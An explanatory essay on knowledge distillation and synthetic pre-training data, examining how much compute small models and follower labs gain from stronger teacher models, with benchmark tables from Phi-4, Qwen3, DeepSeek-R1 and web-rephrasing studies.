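According to the survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher may be the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, rather than the most accurate one. For example, a teacher that gives "cup" a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.60 both choose the same word, so they are equally accurate, but the second is the better teacher if 0.60 is the true frequency.

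Noise removal can't explain every gain. Phuong and Lampert point out that distillation also works on problems whose labels contain no noise. Sparse parity is one such problem. Where noise removal does help, it may save data as well as compute. A student with enough examples could average out the noise by training for longer, but one with few examples may never be able to. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation gave the largest relative gains when data was scarce.

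### Choices and unseen data

A teacher can also save the student effort by removing some of the information. In their second mathematical model, Xie and colleagues asked a student to find the strongest pattern in a large table of numbers after the teacher had removed many of the weaker ones. The student reached the same answer as it would have from the full table. It got there faster, provided the weaker patterns were substantial enough to slow it down and the table was very large for the accuracy required.

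Someone has to choose the topics, difficulty and style of synthetic text. A strong model can help, but a person can also make some of these choices without using any training compute, such as deciding that a student should practise fractions. The choice can determine how much the student learns. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) shows, for a simple classifier, that a student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that the training examples reveal. A student with limited capacity learns only as much of that part as it can represent.

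Finally, a teacher may have learned things from data that the student never saw, such as licensed medical journals, answers written by paid experts, or feedback from millions of users. If a trial result appeared only in one of those journals, the student could not recover it from its own web pages, however long it trained on them. The data processing inequality is no objection here, because the teacher adds information that the student's data lacks.

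One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the student could have gained as much by using more compute on its own data.

| What the teacher passes on | Example | Could more compute on the student's data replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a search | Which six of 100 bits matter | Yes |
| Labels with less noise | How often "cup" comes next | Yes, if the data contains enough similar sentences |
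| A choice of what matters | Which topics to practise | Sometimes, but a person could also make the choice |
| Knowledge from unseen data | A result in a licensed journal | No |

Only the first is plainly compute. A model that learns from a commercial teacher probably gets some of all four, but we can't tell the proportions from its test scores. Busbridge and colleagues, who ran controlled experiments, list several rival explanations for why distillation works and say there is no consensus. Their teachers trained on different text from their students, so we can't tell from the results how much the students gained from their teachers' computation and how much from the extra text the teachers had seen. Training one teacher on exactly the student's text, and another of equal quality on different text, would help to show how much the extra text contributes.

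### Is "borrowed" the right word?

A company that trains a teacher has already used the compute, and training a student doesn't use up the teacher's weights. The company might lose customers to the student, but it doesn't lose any compute. A lender, by contrast, can't spend the money until it is repaid. In this respect, a teacher is more like a published table of logarithms, which one person calculates and any number of others can use.

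The size of the loan is also the compute the student would otherwise have needed to get the same result, which may be much more or much less than the 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP the teacher used. In the parity puzzle, the student saves the same amount whether the teacher found the six positions on its first guess or tested a billion candidates. If the student switched from testing candidates to Gaussian elimination, the same 30-bit message would save it much less.

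A student can also end up better than its teacher, as some did in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues. In experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues, a student reached perfect accuracy after learning from a half-trained network that still made mistakes. This can happen because the student's own training adds to what the teacher provides.

"Reused compute" would be more accurate than "borrowed compute," but "borrowed" does convey that the student depends on earlier work. A student can skip the search for the six positions only if an earlier search has found them, so the first model to solve a problem has to do the search itself.

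## How much do small models and follower labs owe to stronger models?

Several of the best-known families of small models were trained on the outputs of stronger models, though the type of output varied. OpenAI's GPT models wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's Phi series. Google trained its Gemma models on a larger model's probabilities, Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models on both text and probabilities, and DeepSeek trained its small models on worked solutions. Some companies also train on the outputs of a competitor's model, and people disagree about how much of those companies' progress depends on it.

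### Phi-4 and the teacher it outscored

Microsoft began the Phi series in 2023 with the paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*. According to *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which presents a newer synthetic dataset, the series was among the first to show that billions of synthetic tokens could make a small model competitive with much larger ones trained on human writing.

Microsoft trained phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, partly on 50 kinds of synthetic dataset totaling about 400 billion tokens (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). To make them, Microsoft had a language model turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked problems. A model then criticized and revised the results. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the tokens in phi-4's pre-training, which went over the synthetic text about 14 times.

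Abdin and colleagues argue that such text is easier to learn from than human writing. A person who has already solved a mathematical problem may begin the written solution with the answer, so a model training on it has to predict the answer before seeing any of the reasoning. A language model generates each token from the earlier ones, so its solutions rarely contain such jumps.

The Phi-4 Technical Report claims that the model "substantially surpasses" its teacher, GPT-4o, at answering science and mathematics questions. Phi-4 scored 56.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 50.6 for GPT-4o, and 80.4 on MATH against 74.6. GPT-4o did better on the other 11 of the 13 tests in the comparison, including Microsoft's own PhiBench, where it scored 72.4 against 56.2. Phi-4's 5.5-point lead on GPQA is also small, at about 11 of the 198 questions in the version Microsoft used.

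Phi-4's mathematics result looks solid, because Microsoft also tested the model on the American high-school contests of November 2024, which took place after the company had collected the training data. Phi-4 outscored several much larger models on them, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

A student can outperform its teacher if its training includes something the teacher's single answers lack. For phi-4, Microsoft had a model answer each question several times and kept the most common answer. It also ran generated code against tests. In post-training, Microsoft took problems with known solutions, sampled many continuations from different points in an answer, and looked for single tokens that sharply raised or lowered the chance of finishing correctly. It then trained phi-4 to prefer the helpful tokens.

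The checks against known answers seem to have mattered on GPQA, where phi-4 passed its teacher, GPT-4o, only after Microsoft added them. Phi-4 scored 47.3 after fine-tuning on example answers, below GPT-4o. It reached 53.6 after training on the pivotal tokens and 56.1 after a further stage in which GPT-4o judged pairs of answers. On MATH, it was already ahead of GPT-4o after fine-tuning, with 77.1.

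### Gemma and Qwen3 learned from models in the same company

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes the teacher used in pre-training only as "a large model" and adds that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5. Gemma 3 also had a large teacher in post-training. Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 (2026) did too, because its report describes a similar recipe. If so, the small Gemma 4 model that roughly matches Gemma 3 27B owes part of its ability to a teacher.

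Outsiders can't calculate the total compute behind Gemma 3 4B because they don't know the size of its teacher. Not counting the teacher, the model used about 1/22 of the pre-training compute of Gemma 2 27B. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters, running it over the student's 4 trillion training tokens would take 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute of the student's own training. The 22× saving would then shrink to about 7×. With a teacher of 250 billion active parameters, the saving would disappear, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

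Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped most of this. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba first trained them on answers written by the large models, then used on-policy distillation, again with large Qwen3 models as teachers. Alibaba says this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process and gave better results.

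For the second step, the report has fuller results from the test that Thinking Machines quotes, in which Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming questions only:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after training on teachers' answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
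| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Both methods started from a model that had already learned from a teacher, so the reinforcement learning result doesn't show what the student could have done alone. The 1,800 hours also don't include making the teachers. Alibaba gave its largest model 170 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. That model had itself learned from answers by QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model.

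Alibaba also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning only made the student more reliable. Its evidence is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, distillation raised that share from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0%. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is one problem. The gain on AIME 2025 is also one problem, and the two together are too little to support a general conclusion about the two methods.

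*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a new variant of this kind of training. It took a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters from 10 to above 41 on AIME 2024 in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25 in the same number of updates and 35 after 240. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through 105 updates of reinforcement learning. If every update used the same number of tokens, those 105 updates took as much compute as about 490 updates of the smaller model. For a single student, preparing the teacher alone probably took more compute than the 240 updates of reinforcement learning on the student.

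On a logic puzzle in the same experiments, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed halfway through training. It later recovered, but the student still performed worse than its teacher. With the new variant, a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed a teacher more than ten times its size.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts whose answers passed an automatic check for correctness. It then used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples, on which it fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The fine-tuning used only R1's text, without its probabilities. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these six models, although it expected that this would help.

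Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report these scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (37 billion active parameters, 671 billion in all) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
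| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's 9.3 on AIME. But the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen students began as models that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, so their mathematics scores aren't due to R1 alone. The starting model also matters among the largest students. The Llama student has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student but does no better on mathematics.

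DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could reach the same level without R1. It trained the 32-billion-parameter base model directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

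Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model made over 5 million attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text, about 5,000 for each of the 800,000 examples. If the attempts were about that long, reinforcement learning took around 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distillation took around 2.2 × 10²¹, including R1's writing of the examples but not R1's training. So the distilled model apparently did much better with a third of the compute. Reinforcement learning never got this model to 72.6 on AIME, so the gain at equal performance is more than threefold, by an unknown amount.

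The comparison may reflect the size of the base model as much as the training method. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores hardly improved. The method worked well only on larger models. A strong base model sometimes solves a hard problem by chance, which gives the training a correct answer to reward, but a weak one may never solve it. Models distilled from R1 could copy solutions they might not have found themselves.

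Small models can still learn a good deal without a stronger model's outputs. In a later DeepSeek experiment, reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3 on AIME 2024, while the ordinary chat version of the same model scored 7.9. DeepSeek chose a model released before the first reasoning models so that its web training data could not include their reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5, though it started from a newer base model.

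### What the headline costs leave out

In early 2025, a group at Stanford and the University of Washington built a reasoning model called s1-32B. Fine-tuning it took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), or about seven GPU hours, which cost a few tens of dollars to rent. The model got better at solving problems as the researchers let it reason for longer. OpenAI had shown this behaviour in its o1 model but had not explained how to reproduce it.

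The seven hours covered only the last step. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained, and a Google Gemini model wrote the reasoning that s1 learned from. They also collected 59,000 examples and kept 1,000, according to *s1* (2025). Anyone who can get the same base model and teacher can repeat the last step with as little compute, but the seven hours are a poor guide to the compute needed to create a reasoning model where neither exists.

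Other well-known figures have similar gaps:

| Model | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | About 7 GPU hours | Training the base model and Gemini, and writing the examples |
| Qwen3-8B, final distillation | 1,800 GPU hours | Pre-training, the first round of distillation, and training the teachers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Training the base model, and trials on a smaller model |
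| Phi-4 | 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips | Training GPT-4o and generating the synthetic text |

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives the phi-4 figure, which works out to about 970,000 GPU hours, or $1.9 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text would add about a quarter to the pre-training compute. Including GPT-4o's training would add far more.

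DeepSeek's $294,000 figure is more complete in one way, because Guo and colleagues include the $202,000 it took to train R1-Zero, a teacher whose rewritten outputs R1 partly learned from. They don't include the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model both started from, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula.

The compute behind a small model is harder to count when its teachers also learned from other models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used phi-4 to write mathematical dialogues for its own small model, and a small Qwen3 model to translate some of the training data. Nemotron Nano 2 therefore benefited indirectly from GPT-4o, which taught phi-4, and from the large Qwen3 models that taught the small one. Calculating its total compute would require choosing how much of each teacher's training to include.

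### How broad are the gains?

Models trained on a stronger model's output often answer factual questions poorly for how well they reason. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Abdin and colleagues consider the score misleading because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it can't answer, and the test's scoring favours guessing. Their objection is fair, but it can explain only a small part of the gap, because the previous Phi model of the same size scored 7.6, and phi-4 rarely got these questions right even before it was trained to decline.

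Microsoft also ran an experiment that shows the effect of synthetic data more directly. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model with no ordinary web pages at all and compared it with the previous Phi model, which had trained on a mixture:

| Training data | Programming (HumanEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Factual recall (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | +12.1 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +13.3 | +8.1 | −7.7 |

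Adding rewritten web pages halved the loss of factual recall, presumably because the rewriting kept many of the facts. Phi-4 itself trained on ordinary web pages, books and code as well, and its TriviaQA score before post-training was only 0.7 points below its predecessor's. It still invents biographies for unfamiliar names. It also follows detailed formatting instructions poorly, partly because its synthetic data concentrated on questions and reasoning.

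The savings also depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI compared Qwen models distilled from R1 with ordinary models and found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI considers that difference suspicious and warns against using any single benchmark to measure the savings.

R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, is an extreme case. It gets 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but keeps only 19% of the teacher's margin over guessing on GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25%. The student with 32 billion parameters keeps 80% of that margin. GPQA questions need scientific knowledge as well as careful reasoning, and the smallest student has little room to store that knowledge. The 800,000 training examples contain many solution methods but can't contain all the physics, chemistry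 and biology a student might need. The teacher's MATH-500 score is also close to perfect, which leaves less room for the students to differ.

For these reasons, Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Less extreme compression seems to work fairly well. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than their teachers, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

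### Training on a rival's outputs

All the developers above except Microsoft, NVIDIA and the s1 group used teachers they had trained themselves. A company with less compute might use a competitor's model as a teacher. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's Ho asked in April 2026 whether better efficiency could close a gap of that size.

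A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both can train with half the compute, a richer company with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold lead. Ho expects new algorithms to help both sides, since the leading companies have excellent researchers and more compute for experiments. Both sides can also copy each other's published ideas. Distillation can help the follower more, because only the follower has a stronger outside model to learn from.

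Ho estimates that distillation reduces the compute follower companies need by several-fold, but less than ten-fold, across a broad range of abilities. The reduction could be much larger for one narrow skill. Ho calls the evidence patchy. Besides R1's students and OpenAI's mini models, it rests largely on Olmo 3, an open model that used distillation and beat similar open models with a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so Ho treats six-fold as an upper limit.

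Even that limit leaves out the large amount of compute used to produce synthetic data, which the number of training tokens doesn't reflect. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, says the project used millions of GPU hours on a supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to generate that data.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models in violation of its terms. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax and 3.4 million by Moonshot AI, mostly aimed at programming and using software tools, and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which it considers enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. Interconnects expects DeepSeek's much smaller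 number of exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

If Claude used 100 billion parameters for each token (Anthropic doesn't publish the number), writing 400 billion tokens would take roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 2% of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1's training, so these companies would have gained little compute compared with a large training run. Most of the value would come from the training that had already made Claude good at the tasks.

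The US government takes a more serious view. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

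Neither side in these reports says how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation. The number of exchanges doesn't show this either, because training on a strong model's text sometimes makes a student model worse. Interconnects describes learning to use another model's outputs well as a research problem in itself.

### Does distillation replace reinforcement learning or prepare for it?

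Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that followers use text from a rival's model mainly to give their own model its first examples of a skill, in fine-tuning or in the mid-training stage before it. A typical set has about a million prompts with good answers. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Lambert expects the share of a model's ability that comes from distillation to shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning.

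Lambert also doubts that followers depend on the strongest models. Teams building open reasoning datasets have found that a smaller, unexpected model often makes the best teacher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two leading Chinese models of 2026. Lambert thinks a stronger model's text is most useful when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, where its own model can't yet produce good examples.

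DeepSeek's own experiments support the idea that a model can start learning to reason without a teacher. R1-Zero, trained through reinforcement learning alone with no example solutions, scored 77.9 on AIME 2024. R1, which first trained on a small set of edited examples, scored 79.8. The examples and later fine-tuning improved instruction following much more, from 46.6 for R1-Zero to 83.3 for R1. Microsoft AI later tried to train a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, without a teacher's text.

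However, R1-Zero may have had some indirect help. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text in its base model's pre-training data, but Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say the base model may have learned from other powerful models this way. They also say the pre-training data included a large amount of mathematical and programming text, and that the worked reasoning in it helped the model produce plausible first attempts that reinforcement learning could improve.

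The results for small models are harder to fit with Lambert's account, because in two cases the teacher provided much more than a starting point. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it beat the version trained that way. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model gained more from a second round of distillation than from reinforcement learning, and the distillation took a tenth as many GPU hours.

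Lambert, though, is writing about large models that compete near the frontier, while both of these students were far smaller than their teachers. Their developers could also run the teachers as much as they liked, and Alibaba's student learned from its teacher's probabilities, which commercial services normally don't provide in full. A large follower model with access only to a rival's text gets weaker help and has a smaller gap to close.

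Small models probably get much of their reasoning ability from stronger ones, while large models from follower labs probably gain less, and their gain is harder to measure. Ho's several-fold estimate is a reasonable guess for these large models, but it relies mostly on evidence from small models and broad comparisons between products. A direct test would train the same large model twice, once with a rival's text in its fine-tuning data and once with examples from its own earlier versions or from human experts, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. The difference in final scores would show how much of the advantage from the rival's text remained after reinforcement learning.

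## Does synthetic training data need a stronger model to write it?

If synthetic data saves compute by passing on what a teacher learned in its own training, a stronger teacher should write better data. Researchers can test this by having teachers of different sizes write the training text, then training identical students on each version. The prediction mostly fails for pre-training text, where larger teachers have made little difference above a modest level of skill. Results are more mixed for worked solutions to problems.

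### How rephrasing works

Most of these tests concern rephrased web pages. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, used a simple recipe:

1. Take a passage of up to 300 tokens from a web page. With longer passages, the writer often lost information.
2. Give it to a model that can follow instructions, with a prompt that asks for a certain style, such as "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia" or a series of questions and answers.
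3. Save the rewritten passage, and keep the original too.
4. Train the student on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that it also learns to handle typos, symbols and untidy formatting.

Suppose a forum post reads "pump leaking again lol, seal was dried out, new one 4 bucks". A model might rewrite this as "Why was the pump leaking? Its seal had dried out. A new seal costs four dollars." All the facts in this version come from the post. But if the model adds that rubber hardens with age, that fact comes from its own training.

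Maini and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite part of C4, the web text Busbridge and colleagues used in their experiments. Students with 1.3 billion parameters then needed about a third of the usual training compute, not counting the compute for rewriting. A smaller test compared four writers. Students predicted text better after training on output from Mistral-7B or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model than on output from Vicuna, an older model with 13 billion parameters. A much smaller model that had learned to paraphrase from Vicuna was clearly the worst writer, though its text still helped.

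### Larger writers add little

Maini later co-led a bigger study at DatologyAI, *BeyondWeb* (2025). Its headline result was that an 8-billion-parameter model reached the same performance 7.7 times faster when trained on DatologyAI's data than on ordinary web text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also favours its method, because the company rewrote carefully selected pages, while the ordinary text had very little filtering. The speed-up was 2.7 times against Nemotron-Synth, a strong public synthetic dataset. Neither figure includes the compute used for rewriting.

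In controlled tests, the company trained students with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion rewritten tokens, and scored them on 14 benchmarks. Students that saw the web text twice instead averaged 45.5%. With rewritten text from Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the averages were 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Most of the gain from using a larger writer therefore came between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

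A model's own benchmark scores were also a poor predictor of how good its training text would be. Of four models from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest scores but wrote the best training text. Phi-4, which had the highest scores and twice as many parameters, came second. The results from the four models' text were within one point of each other, so the exact order may not mean much. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* likewise found bigger differences between model families than between model sizes.

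In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained about 200 student models, each with 1 billion parameters, on mixtures that contained text rewritten by Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better training data than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion-parameter model's questions and answers were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its polished prose was worse. Each student trained on only 5 billion tokens, at most 20% of them synthetic, so the test could have missed advantages that appear in longer runs.

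The most detailed test comes from Hugging Face. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, asked five sizes of Gemma 3 to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. They trained students of four sizes on 21 billion tokens each, half of them synthetic. These are the students' average scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Student's parameters | 270-million writer | 1-billion writer | 4-billion writer | 12-billion writer | 27-billion writer |
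|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The smallest writer was clearly too weak. Increasing the writer's size beyond 1 billion parameters brought no steady improvement, even for a student six times larger than its writer. The two larger students did slightly better with the 12-billion-parameter writer than with the 1-billion one, but the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Very large students, trained for much longer, might benefit more from a strong writer.

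Harder rewriting tasks need a somewhat stronger model. One prompt has the model analyse a page and plan improvements before rewriting it in the original author's voice. With that prompt, using a 4-billion-parameter model gave a score of 14.6, compared with 13.7 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

### The prompt matters more than the writer

In the same experiments, changing the prompt had a much bigger effect than changing the model that rewrote the pages. When the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model rewrote the same pages, students scored 15.3 after training on word problems, 14.8 after training on tables, and 11.8 after training on textbook-style passages of extracted facts. Students trained on the original pages alone also scored 11.8.

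Some of this gain may come from training text that looks more like the tests. Tables followed by a question greatly improved results on SQuAD, a reading test, while synthetic text in every format lowered results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that matches a benchmark's format.

Variety seems to matter too. SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote better training data than a Qwen model of the same size, although only 68% of its word problems had complete solutions, compared with 100% of Qwen's. Qwen started 115 of 1,000 problems with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may be the real reason its data was better.

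Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. DatologyAI found that replacing half of a good dataset with raw low-quality pages gave an average score of 45.6%. Rewriting those pages first raised the average to 48.6%, and rewriting the good pages instead gave 49.2%. The gain from rewriting is probably smaller when the original text is already good, as *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports.

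### How much of the text should be synthetic?

Students usually do best on a mixture of original and synthetic text, but researchers disagree about the right proportions. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text alone trained a model no faster than ordinary web text. When they mixed one part rewritten text with two parts web text, students reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. For textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from keywords, the best share was often below 5% in small runs, and training on those chapters alone gave a much higher loss than training on web text.

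Hugging Face found improvements at every share from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%. The two teams measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues measured how well students predicted many kinds of human writing, including untidy text that a writing model rarely produces. Hugging Face used benchmarks, many of which resemble the synthetic questions and answers. Maini and colleagues saw the same contrast when they dropped the original text. Scores on question-answering tests barely changed when the rewritten text was in question-and-answer format, but the students became worse at predicting ordinary writing.

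DatologyAI kept the synthetic share at 40% or 50%, so its results don't help settle the matter. Kang and colleagues also found that large models tolerated a high synthetic share less well than small ones. Their fitted curves still predict that, with unlimited compute, a mixture of synthetic and web text would reach a lower loss than web text alone. That would be a gain at the frontier, but the prediction is extrapolated from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web text, and a good filter might have provided some of the same benefit.

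### Small writers still have a lot of training behind them

The writers were still not weak compared with the students. Gemma 3 4B used about 120 times as much pre-training compute as the largest student in Hugging Face's experiment. Every Gemma 3 model also had a teacher, so even the 1-billion-parameter version depends on more compute than its own training used.

This may also help explain why the smallest model that can write adequate synthetic data seems to be getting smaller. Kang and colleagues needed 8 billion parameters with models from 2024, while Hugging Face needed only 1 billion with models from 2025. Their prompts and tests differed, but small models had also improved, partly because they were trained on larger models' outputs.

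A better test uses a writer model no stronger than the model it helps train. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which models continued pre-training on 1.3 million tokens of text and on rewritten versions of it. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both got better at answering questions when a model of their own size did the rewriting. Stronger writers increased the gains only up to a point. This suggests that rewriting can help without a stronger model, though these models had already trained on a great deal of other text.

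### What a trillion rewritten tokens cost

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters rewrites 1 trillion tokens of web text into 1 trillion new tokens. It has to read the old text and write the new, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token each time:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

Training a student of the same size on the new text takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, so the rewriting adds two thirds to the training compute. This proportion is far larger for a small student and almost negligible for a big one.

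The table is for a 3-trillion-token training run that is one-third new text and is assumed to do as well as ordinary training on 15 trillion tokens. That fivefold saving is at the low end of the range Kang and colleagues report, but they measured it against unfiltered text, so it probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. The last two columns show how much of the saving remains after adding the compute for rewriting.

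| Student | Training on the rewritten trillion (FLOP) | Saving with an 8-billion writer | Saving with a 70-billion writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1.8× | 0.3× |
| 8 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | 4.1× | 1.7× |
| 70 billion parameters | 4.2 × 10²³ | 4.9× | 4.1× |

With a large writer and a single small student, rewriting uses three times as much compute as training longer on ordinary text would. Training more students on the rewritten text would spread that compute among them. These figures exclude the writer's own training. If the 8-billion-parameter writer had trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 22 times as much as the rewriting.

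Generating text takes more chip time than its FLOP count suggests, because it uses chips less efficiently than training does. Maini and colleagues spent about 25,000 GPU hours rewriting 85 billion tokens. They estimated that training a 1.3-billion-parameter student on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU hours, though the training speed they give implies nearly 11,000. The chip time needed to generate text has since fallen. Hugging Face produced its 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset with SmolLM2 in about 14,700 hours on H100 chips, or about 30,000 hours per trillion tokens. It estimates that REWIRE, a rival dataset written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens, or 880,000 per trillion.

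*RePro* (2025) compares two models of about 1 billion parameters at equal total compute, including the compute used for rewriting. One trained partly on rewritten text. The other trained for longer on original text, making four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens. The first model did better in all five categories of test. Rewriting can therefore save compute even after counting the writer's inference, at least when good text is so scarce that the alternative is to repeat it.

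### Cheap teachers for reasoning

Worked solutions are different, because the teacher has to solve the problem. A stronger teacher should have a clear advantage, but it also uses more compute per attempt.

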